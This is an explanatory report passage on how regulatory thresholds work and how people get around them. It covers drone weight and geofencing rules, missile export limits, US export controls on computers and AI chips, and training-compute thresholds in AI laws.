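| C1 | Under 900 g, or under 80 joules transmitted to the head | 19 m/s | 120 m |
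| C2 | Under 4 kg | No limit | 120 m |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | No limit | 120 m |

From C1 upwards, the manufacturer can instead fit a height limit that the pilot can adjust. These limits work much like the one on electric bicycles. A company can sell a drone that goes faster than 19 metres per second, but must put it in a class with stricter rules on where people may fly it.

The C1 class uses the same injury energy as the American task force but allows a drone more than three times as heavy. Different assumptions about the fall could explain the entire difference. A 900 g drone would hit the ground with about 1,080 joules under the task force's assumptions about drag and area. If the drag coefficient were 1, the area were 0.03 square metres and a third of the energy passed to the person, the person would receive about 72 joules, just within the limit.

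The 120-metre ceiling has the simpler purpose of keeping drones below most other aircraft. The American limit is 400 feet (122 metres), because aeroplanes outside towns must generally stay at least 500 feet from people and buildings.

### Drones that weigh 249 grams

Manufacturers soon designed drones to fit under the thresholds. In 2019 DJI released the Mavic Mini, a camera drone that weighed 249 g. Japan's threshold was then 200 g, so DJI sold a 199 g version there with a smaller battery, which cut the flight time from 30 minutes to 18. Japan lowered its threshold to 100 g in June 2022, so the lighter version lost its exemption.

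Companies have done the same at 900 g. DJI brought a model for commercial pilots into the C1 class by fitting a lighter battery and quieter propellers, according to the dealer heliguy's *DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise Series C1*. Missile makers had already done this in response to export limits, and chip designers later did it in response to limits on computing power.

A lighter drone is less likely to injure someone it falls on, so the threshold pushed companies towards products that were safer in that respect. But weight is a poor measure of how far a drone can fly or what its camera can capture. As motors, batteries and cameras improved, a 249 g drone could do much of what once required a heavier one.

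Britain lowered its threshold for this reason. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) accepts that 250 g may once have been appropriate but argues that many "highly capable" drones now weigh less. Since 1 January 2026, anyone flying a drone of 100 g or more outdoors has had to pass a free online test. According to the authority's guidance, owners must also register a drone if it weighs at least 250 g, or at least 100 g if it has a camera, since a camera can cause harm that doesn't depend on the drone's weight.

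The CAA had first proposed testing everyone, however light their drone, and had asked whether to exempt the lightest drones, with a cutoff somewhere between 50 and 100 g. Of those who gave a view, 70 per cent opposed extending the test and 79 per cent opposed a new weight threshold. Respondents were self-selected, and 77 per cent of the online responses came from model-aircraft flyers. Average support for the two ideas was 14 per cent among model flyers and 46 per cent among other respondents. The CAA chose 100 g because lighter drones "pose limited safety and security risks", but its review contains no calculation like the American one. By the task force's formula, a 100 g drone with the same area would hit with about 13 joules.

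### How many people comply?

Few figures show how well people follow these rules. More than 600,000 Americans had registered by late 2016, and the FAA estimated that each owned three drones, or about 1.8 million altogether. Stockwell and Schulman thought Americans owned at least 3 million. The difference of about 1.2 million includes both drones whose owners broke the rule and drones light enough to be exempt, so it doesn't give a compliance rate. The registration rule also lapsed for hobbyists for part of 2017, after a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA lacked the authority to impose it. Congress restored it that December.

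In Britain, only 21 per cent of drone users in a 2023 survey could name the 400-foot limit without prompting. The survey didn't measure whether they kept to the limit, but a pilot who doesn't know it can comply only by luck or because the drone enforces it. The CAA cited the figure as a reason to extend its test. Its *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* (2025) estimated that the lower threshold could affect up to 500,000 flyers.

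### No-fly zones in the firmware

A drone's firmware, the software built into it, can enforce some limits. DJI's drones compared their GPS position with a map of restricted areas such as airports, a system known in the industry as geofencing. The app warned pilots when they flew near a restricted area, and the drone would not enter it. Fortune (2015) reported that DJI was about to release a "mandatory" update to this system for its drones in the United States and Europe. DJI was working with a startup to add temporary restrictions, such as those over sports stadiums during events.

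No American rule required any of this. But DJI made most of the world's consumer drones, so its software reached more pilots than the FAA's inspectors could.

Owners found ways to remove the limits, as owners of electric bicycles do. By 2017 a Russian company called Coptersafe was selling modifications that switched off DJI's no-fly zones and height limit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian programmers distributed replacement firmware, known as "1001", that removed restrictions on DJI drones for soldiers at the front. Most hobbyists probably never tried, so geofencing was better at preventing mistakes than at stopping determined users.

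DJI ended the enforced zones in the United States on 13 January 2025. Its drones now show the FAA's map, and the former no-fly zones have become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot gets an alert but can still fly. DJI (2025) said the change followed a similar one in the European Union in 2024 and fitted the aims of the FAA's Remote ID rule, which requires drones to broadcast their identity and position. According to DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025), the change places full responsibility for safety on the operator.

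Four days earlier, a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over the Los Angeles wildfires and left a hole in its wing. The drone's pilot had flown it more than 2.5 km away and lost sight of it. The pilot's lawyers later said their client had relied on the drone's geofencing, which had failed to stop the flight. The accident is a reason to regret the removal of geofencing, but also to doubt how well it had worked.

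Britain is moving in the opposite direction. New models in its equivalents of classes C1 to C3 have had to warn pilots about restricted airspace since January 2026, and the CAA recommended extending the requirement to camera drones of 100 g or more in 2028. It eventually wants geofencing, which 56 per cent of those who gave a view supported. The CAA's *Opinion and Instruction Document* leaves home-built drones out of the warning requirement, which would be hard to enforce on them anyway because they have no manufacturer to inspect.

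### Flying out of sight

American drone pilots must normally keep the aircraft in sight, which rules out most deliveries and long inspections unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, to make longer flights routine. It would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), including payload, to fly at up to 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, 2025). That weight limit is 2,400 times the registration threshold and matches the one the FAA had long used for light-sport aeroplanes.

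The proposal keeps the height limit but relaxes the distance limit, so drones and low-flying aircraft would need another way to avoid each other. Many small aircraft don't broadcast their position, and under the proposal these would sometimes have to give way to drones, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). They would not have to do so near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association objected and wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whatever its equipment.

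Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for a final rule, but the FAA missed it. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under White House review on 8 December. Operators therefore still need waivers.

The United States has also restricted drones by origin. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones for sale, although people can keep flying drones they already own. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that the commission expects the ban to strengthen American manufacturers, but that it is unclear how it will do so soon. The ban covers new Chinese camera drones whether they weigh 249 g or 20 kg, so manufacturers can't avoid it by designing a lighter model.

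### The 300 km and 500 kg line

The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose speed threshold for GPS receivers is still in force, also sets a limit for whole missiles and drones. Seven Western countries founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They agreed to a "strong presumption" against exporting any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, a class called Category I. The founders chose 500 kg as the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead, and 300 km as the distance that mattered in the smallest regions where a country might use one.

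A missile with a lighter warhead can carry more fuel and fly farther, so officials have to look beyond the advertised figures and judge what range and payload a design could achieve. They measure a drone's range as its longest one-way flight at its most efficient speed, regardless of how far its radio link reaches. A second category covers drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load, and members decide on those sales case by case.

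Some exported missiles fall just under the limit. Russia offered its Iskander-E with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia stated a range of 290 km for their jointly developed BrahMos cruise missile while India was outside the regime. They extended the range after India joined in 2016.

The limit suited drones less well. In 1987 large drones were mostly used for gunnery practice or reconnaissance, and a buyer might have turned one into a cruise missile. The American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 300 km, falls into Category I even though it is meant to return from its missions. The United States sold it to a few close allies and refused most other countries.

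China never joined the regime and sold armed drones to several countries Washington had refused. Jordan bought Chinese CH-4s after the United States turned down its request for Predators, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq also bought Chinese models. The substitutes weren't always good, and Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. Turkey is a member, but its popular Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kg, well below the payload threshold.

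The United States tried for more than two years to persuade the other members to change the rule, but any change requires consensus. In July 2020 it announced that it would reinterpret the rule on its own, treating Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they were in the less restricted category. A Reaper flies at under 500 km/h, while many cruise missiles exceed 800. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review sales of large drones as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft. The 300 km and 500 kg threshold is still in the regime's text, but the United States no longer treats it as a reason to refuse drone sales.

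### Home-built drones at war

The war in Ukraine has shown that a heavy payload matters little to some attackers. Russia has fired thousands of Shahed drones, an Iranian design that carries about 50 kg of explosive for more than 1,000 km at under 200 km/h. The Shahed's range puts it in the regime's second category, but its payload is only a tenth of what the first category requires. By the American speed test of 2020, it would seem less like a missile than the faster Reaper does, even though it flies only one way, as a missile does. Russia, a member of the regime, bought the drones from Iran, which is not a member, and then built a factory to make its own.

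Ukraine went further in building drones from ordinary parts. Its government says Ukrainian companies and volunteers made more than a million in 2024, most of them small racing-style quadcopters with explosives attached. Builders buy motors, cameras and circuit boards separately and load open-source flight software, so the drone has no height limit or no-fly zone unless they add one. Registration thresholds and product classes don't apply to weapons in wartime, but the same parts and software are available to civilians elsewhere.

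Range limits are also based on the assumption that a drone takes off from its owner's territory. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers, some of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The drones needed a range of at most a few kilometres.

The best remaining control point is probably the supply of parts, much of which comes from China. Since September 2023 China has required export licences for some drone engines, cameras and radio equipment. Both armies have continued to get parts, often through intermediaries.

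## What happened when computing power itself was capped?

The United States has twice tried to limit how much computing power it exports. From the early 1990s it required licences for fast computers, and within ten years it had raised the limit almost a thousandfold as ordinary machines caught up. In October 2022 it set limits on the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American company that dominates this market, responded with chips that fell just within the limits, while some Chinese companies smuggled better ones or rented them abroad. The limits have still made computing power scarcer in China, but the US government has changed what it aims to withhold several times, which makes it harder to judge how well they worked.

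### A speed limit for computers

Officials feared other countries would use fast computers to design weapons, especially nuclear ones. They rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which engineers could calculate from the design without running it. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that the rating depended almost entirely on the processor's clock rate. The rating left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. Experts who met in December 1997 found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

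Speed was also only loosely related to the nuclear danger. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) describes an Energy Department study which concluded that fast computers help most when a country has data from past nuclear tests to use in its simulations. China's programme stood to gain the most, especially if a treaty banned further testing. A country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

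In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy anything. Tier 2, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. In tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The government refused nearly all sales to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

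McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the increases that followed. For civilian buyers in China and Russia, the limits were:

| Date | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

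The limit rose 974-fold over the decade, doubling about once a year. Moore's law, at one doubling every 18 months, would account for only a hundredfold increase. Part of the difference came from manufacturers putting more processors in each machine. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the threshold the government had used to define a high-performance computer in 1992.

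### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed these increases and repeatedly complained that officials had not shown why the new limits were safe. Officials based the 1996 limits on a Stanford University study that called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS already "uncontrollable" and predicted that 7,000 MTOPS machines would be by 1997. GAO found no evidence or analysis behind either claim. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study called uncontrollable.

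GAO found that Japan, Germany and Britain, home to the main foreign competitors, had export controls similar to the American ones. Computers above 2,000 MTOPS were therefore not readily available to China or Russia without restrictions, which made foreign availability a weaker argument against the American controls than the computer industry suggested. The machines became hard to control largely because American companies sold so many of them.

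Officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because computer companies expected an eight-processor machine rated slightly lower, at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available by early 2001. Congress had told the president to assess every military use of computers up to the new level. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 such uses, and GAO found that the president's report covered 22.

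Setting a limit just above the mass market is reasonable if officials can't track machines that sell in the tens of thousands each month. But a limit set this way isn't based on which computers are dangerous. President Clinton more or less conceded this in January 2001, when he said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard. He kept them because a 1998 law required them.

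The next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, matched the rating of a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. The Bush administration predicted that such machines would become widely available in early 2002. According to IT World Canada, the auditors found that this had not happened and that officials had relied too heavily on evidence from industry associations.

In February 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and the new formula multiplied a machine's peak rate by a weight that depended on its type of processor:

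adjusted peak performance = weight × peak rate in teraflops

The weight in weighted teraflops (WT) was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 WT, so a machine without vector processors could reach 2.5 teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) agreed that officials had gathered a lot of data but found no record of how they used it to choose 0.75. The new limit would exempt all but one of the 29 computers that officials had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002.

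The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical and that computers become obsolete within three to six years. The auditors answered that a computer too old for the American government could still be useful to another country. The obsolescence argument applies even more strongly to the limit itself. In a 2023 revision, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) noted that a single processor would soon reach 2 WT, more than twice what the 2006 rule had allowed for a whole machine.

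### Clusters of ordinary machines

A country that couldn't buy one fast computer could link many slower ones into a cluster. Software divides a problem among the computers, which work on it at the same time and exchange results over a network. According to GAO, by 1999 engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit on a single machine was 28,000, even after the increase of August 2000. An Indian computing centre that the Commerce Department had listed as a weapons-proliferation risk advertised its own cluster design.

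Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and manage the data by hand. Clusters with poor networks were also slow at problems whose parts constantly need each other's results. These drawbacks shrank as software and networks improved. A Commerce Department advisory committee examined three alternative metrics, but none solved the problem.

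Buyers could get around the cap by clustering computers, because the rule rated single machines and a weapons designer cares about total computing power. Other failures were in enforcement, and a better formula would not have helped with them. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. China allowed no inspections of exported computers until 1998, and in January 2002 an American official put the backlog of inspections at about 700.

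### Chips with a slower connection

Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together, so a rule for AI chips had to deal with clustering from the start. Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both a processing performance of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes (GB) per second for exchanging data with other chips. GAO reports that BIS justified the rule by saying China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and spy.

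The performance score combined speed with precision:

processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip can usually multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying its speed by the number of bits gives roughly the same score for both. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection runs at 600 GB per second, so it reached both limits.

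Nvidia then made the A800 for China. It had the same processing performance, 4,992, but its connection ran at 400 GB per second, and that one change made it legal to export. Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the performance limit, but could be exported because its connection was slow.

Chinese engineers could use software to partly make up for a slow connection between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its December 2024 technical report. Its programmers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, for moving data, and arranged the work so that chips calculated while they waited for messages. This took a good deal of programming effort, but a cut in processing performance would have been much harder to program around.

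### The 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from the rule. It explained that chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI, according to Export Compliance Daily. It renamed the performance score total processing performance (TPP) and added a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the new rules place a data-centre chip under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Chips for other purposes, such as gaming, are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

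BIS added density to stop companies from simply buying more, smaller chips, as Squire Patton Boggs (2023), another law firm, explains. If a manufacturer split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have only a third of the A100's area, about 275 of its 826 square millimetres, so its density would still be about 6.04, the same as the whole chip's, and the rule would cover all three.

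The A800 and H800 failed the new test immediately, and Nvidia designed the H20 to pass it narrowly, just as the 249 g drone was designed to fall slightly below its weight limit. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

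The 2023 rule set no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. When a chip runs a model for a single user, it has to read nearly all the model's weights to produce each token, so it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 GB. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens per second with this model, while the H100 reads 3,350 GB per second and can produce at most 48. The H20 was therefore potentially faster than the H100 at this task, although it was nearly seven times slower at the arithmetic that dominates training.

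The H20 showed that a chip's TPP is an imperfect measure of the harm it could enable. A limit on TPP suits the aim of slowing the training of new models fairly well, but it does much less to stop China from running the models it already has. Running models became more important as developers built ones that generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and as training came to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times.

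### Washington changes its mind

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP of about 15,800. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would now review license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB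 per second, so BIS seems to have set both limits to fit an existing product, as European lawmakers reportedly did with the Yamaha bicycle.

The law firm Pillsbury summarises the conditions attached to the new limits. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. Buyers must have procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The cap on shipments addresses a gap in per-chip limits, which can't stop a buyer with enough permitted chips from building a very large cluster.

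The government chose to allow sales of the H200 even though its TPP is more than three times the figure that still triggers a licence, so none of this was a failure of measurement. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. Opponents reply that China will use the American chips while it builds its own. Both could be right, and changing the TPP limit would not settle the disagreement.

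In January 2025 the Biden administration published a broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026.

### Renting chips abroad

Export rules block chip shipments to China, but a Chinese company can rent chips in another country over the internet. Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of American cloud companies. This was mostly a gap in the rule's scope, because the chips could be in Malaysia with all the required licences.

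A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences to import the chips, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on.

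"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need just over a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network, which avoids the mistake of rating each machine separately. Companies may still look for ways to stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, which need similar chips, so officials will have to check what customers run.

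These were the main limits at the end of November 2026:

| What officials measure | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One data-centre chip | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Licence required for China |
| One data-centre chip, lower band | TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | Licence required for China, with some exceptions |
| One chip for sale to China | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB per second | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
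| Total power rented to Chinese companies | 12 million TPP | Licence required for the data centre's chips |

### Smuggling

Many restricted chips reached China anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that these chips use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip and its share of the servers, networking and cooling draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Both estimates are uncertain because smuggling is secret, but even 140,000 chips are enough for several large training clusters.

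Some of the trade is fairly open. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300s, a newer chip far above the limits for China, went on sale after the November rule. One vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a company that arranged about $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Members of Congress are asking whether the Commerce Department mishandled its investigation of the case, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

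These are enforcement failures. The B300 exceeds every version of the limit, so no change to the formula would have kept it out of Shenzhen. Chips are easier to stop than encryption software because somebody has to make and ship them, but they are small and valuable, and one server holds eight, so they can still be smuggled.

### Have the limits slowed China down?

Prices suggest that chips are scarce. In early November 2026, before the new rule, a rack of B300s cost $2.8 million on the Chinese black market (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Legal chips and rented chips were both running short. The rental rule also seems to have had an immediate effect. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled within about two weeks. Some of that business may return once data centres get licences.

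Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been the problem. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than leading American ones because it had been trained with less compute. Developers have some reason to exaggerate a handicap, but DeepSeek was also admitting a weakness in its own product.

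Scarcity probably encouraged some of the efficiency gains at Chinese companies, as the usual counterargument holds, but efficiency doesn't close the gap with a competitor that has the same methods and ten times the hardware. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, a remarkably low figure, though it left out earlier experiments and staff. American developers have also been cutting the cost of training without a shortage, and DeepSeek publishes its methods, so companies with more chips can use them too.

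Chinese chips are a more lasting threat to the limits. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is slower than the H100 but five times as fast as the H20. Huawei makes up for the lower speed by linking 384 of the chips into one system, the CloudMatrix 384. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that this system had about 1.7 times the processing performance of Nvidia's best 72-chip system but used almost four times as much electricity.

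It is hard to say how much of this the limits caused. China was already trying to build its own chip industry, and the export rules gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy its chips. Many of the early 910C chips also contained parts that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made for an intermediary without knowing they were for Huawei. Separate American controls on chipmaking machines have kept Huawei's output well below Nvidia's. Those controls are easier to enforce than limits on finished chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced machines and their engineers have to install and maintain them.

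## Do thresholds on training compute catch the AI models they are meant to catch?

Several laws single out large AI models by the total number of operations used to train them, whereas the chip rules limit how fast a machine may be. The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations probably still covers the leading American models. California and New York chose 10<sup>26</sup>, which no longer covers all of them. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

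### Why regulators chose compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons for regulating AI through compute. A large training run is detectable because it needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Compute is excludable, meaning a government can keep people from getting the chips, as the United States tries to do with China. Compute can also be expressed as a number. Algorithms are much harder to control, since people can email each other a better training method.

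Compute also gives early warning, because a developer can estimate the total compute before training starts. Testers can't measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then somebody could steal it.

### Counting the operations

Pretraining compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters (the weights) × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. It takes two operations to multiply the weight by a number and add the result to a running total, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards.

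Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

The model is therefore almost four times over the European threshold but at only 38 per cent of the Californian one.

An inspector could check this figure against the hardware:

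training compute = number of chips × seconds × rated speed × share of that speed achieved

Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Meta's compute total implies that they ran at 35 per cent of that speed, which is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A check like this would expose a developer who understated its compute tenfold, but probably not one who understated it by a quarter.

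The formula should include only the weights that each token uses. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. A model close to the frontier was therefore below the threshold before the EU's duties began to apply.

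The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate in advance, because the developer can keep going for as long as the model keeps improving. But California counts it toward the threshold, along with the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can therefore cross the threshold well after pretraining ends.

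### What happens above the line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first of these rules. Developers training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the government about the training, their protection of the weights and the model's results in safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, if their internal network was fast enough. A cluster of that size, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

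The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission disagrees, the company has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold mainly determines whether the company or the Commission has to make the case, because the Commission can also designate a model below it, using criteria such as test results and number of users.

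California's SB 53 applies at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute and adds a test of company size. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a developer that reaches only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law only requires companies to explain what, if anything, they do about safety, and doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet.

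New York's RAISE Act also sets its training compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

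| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological data | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Presumption of systemic risk, with testing, security and incident reports | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Transparency report, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
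| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

All four are trigger thresholds. A company may train a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations in California or the EU as long as it completes the required paperwork and, in the EU, manages the risks. Even these fairly light rules have opponents in Washington. The Justice Department has a task force whose targets include California's AI laws (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

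Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. When lawmakers picked the thresholds, the European one was therefore about half that amount and the American one about five times that amount.

### The same ability for less

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, through better network designs, cleaner data and better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, then after *t* years

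compute needed = compute needed today ÷ 6<sup>*t*</sup>

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years (10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 36). It would fall below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.29 years).

The rate is uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which give very different answers:

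| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | Time to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 months |

The top figure is probably too high for this purpose. A reader of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that the figure depends heavily on models such as Grok 3 and Llama, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can match an inefficient model with far less compute, but that is weak evidence of how fast the best methods improve.

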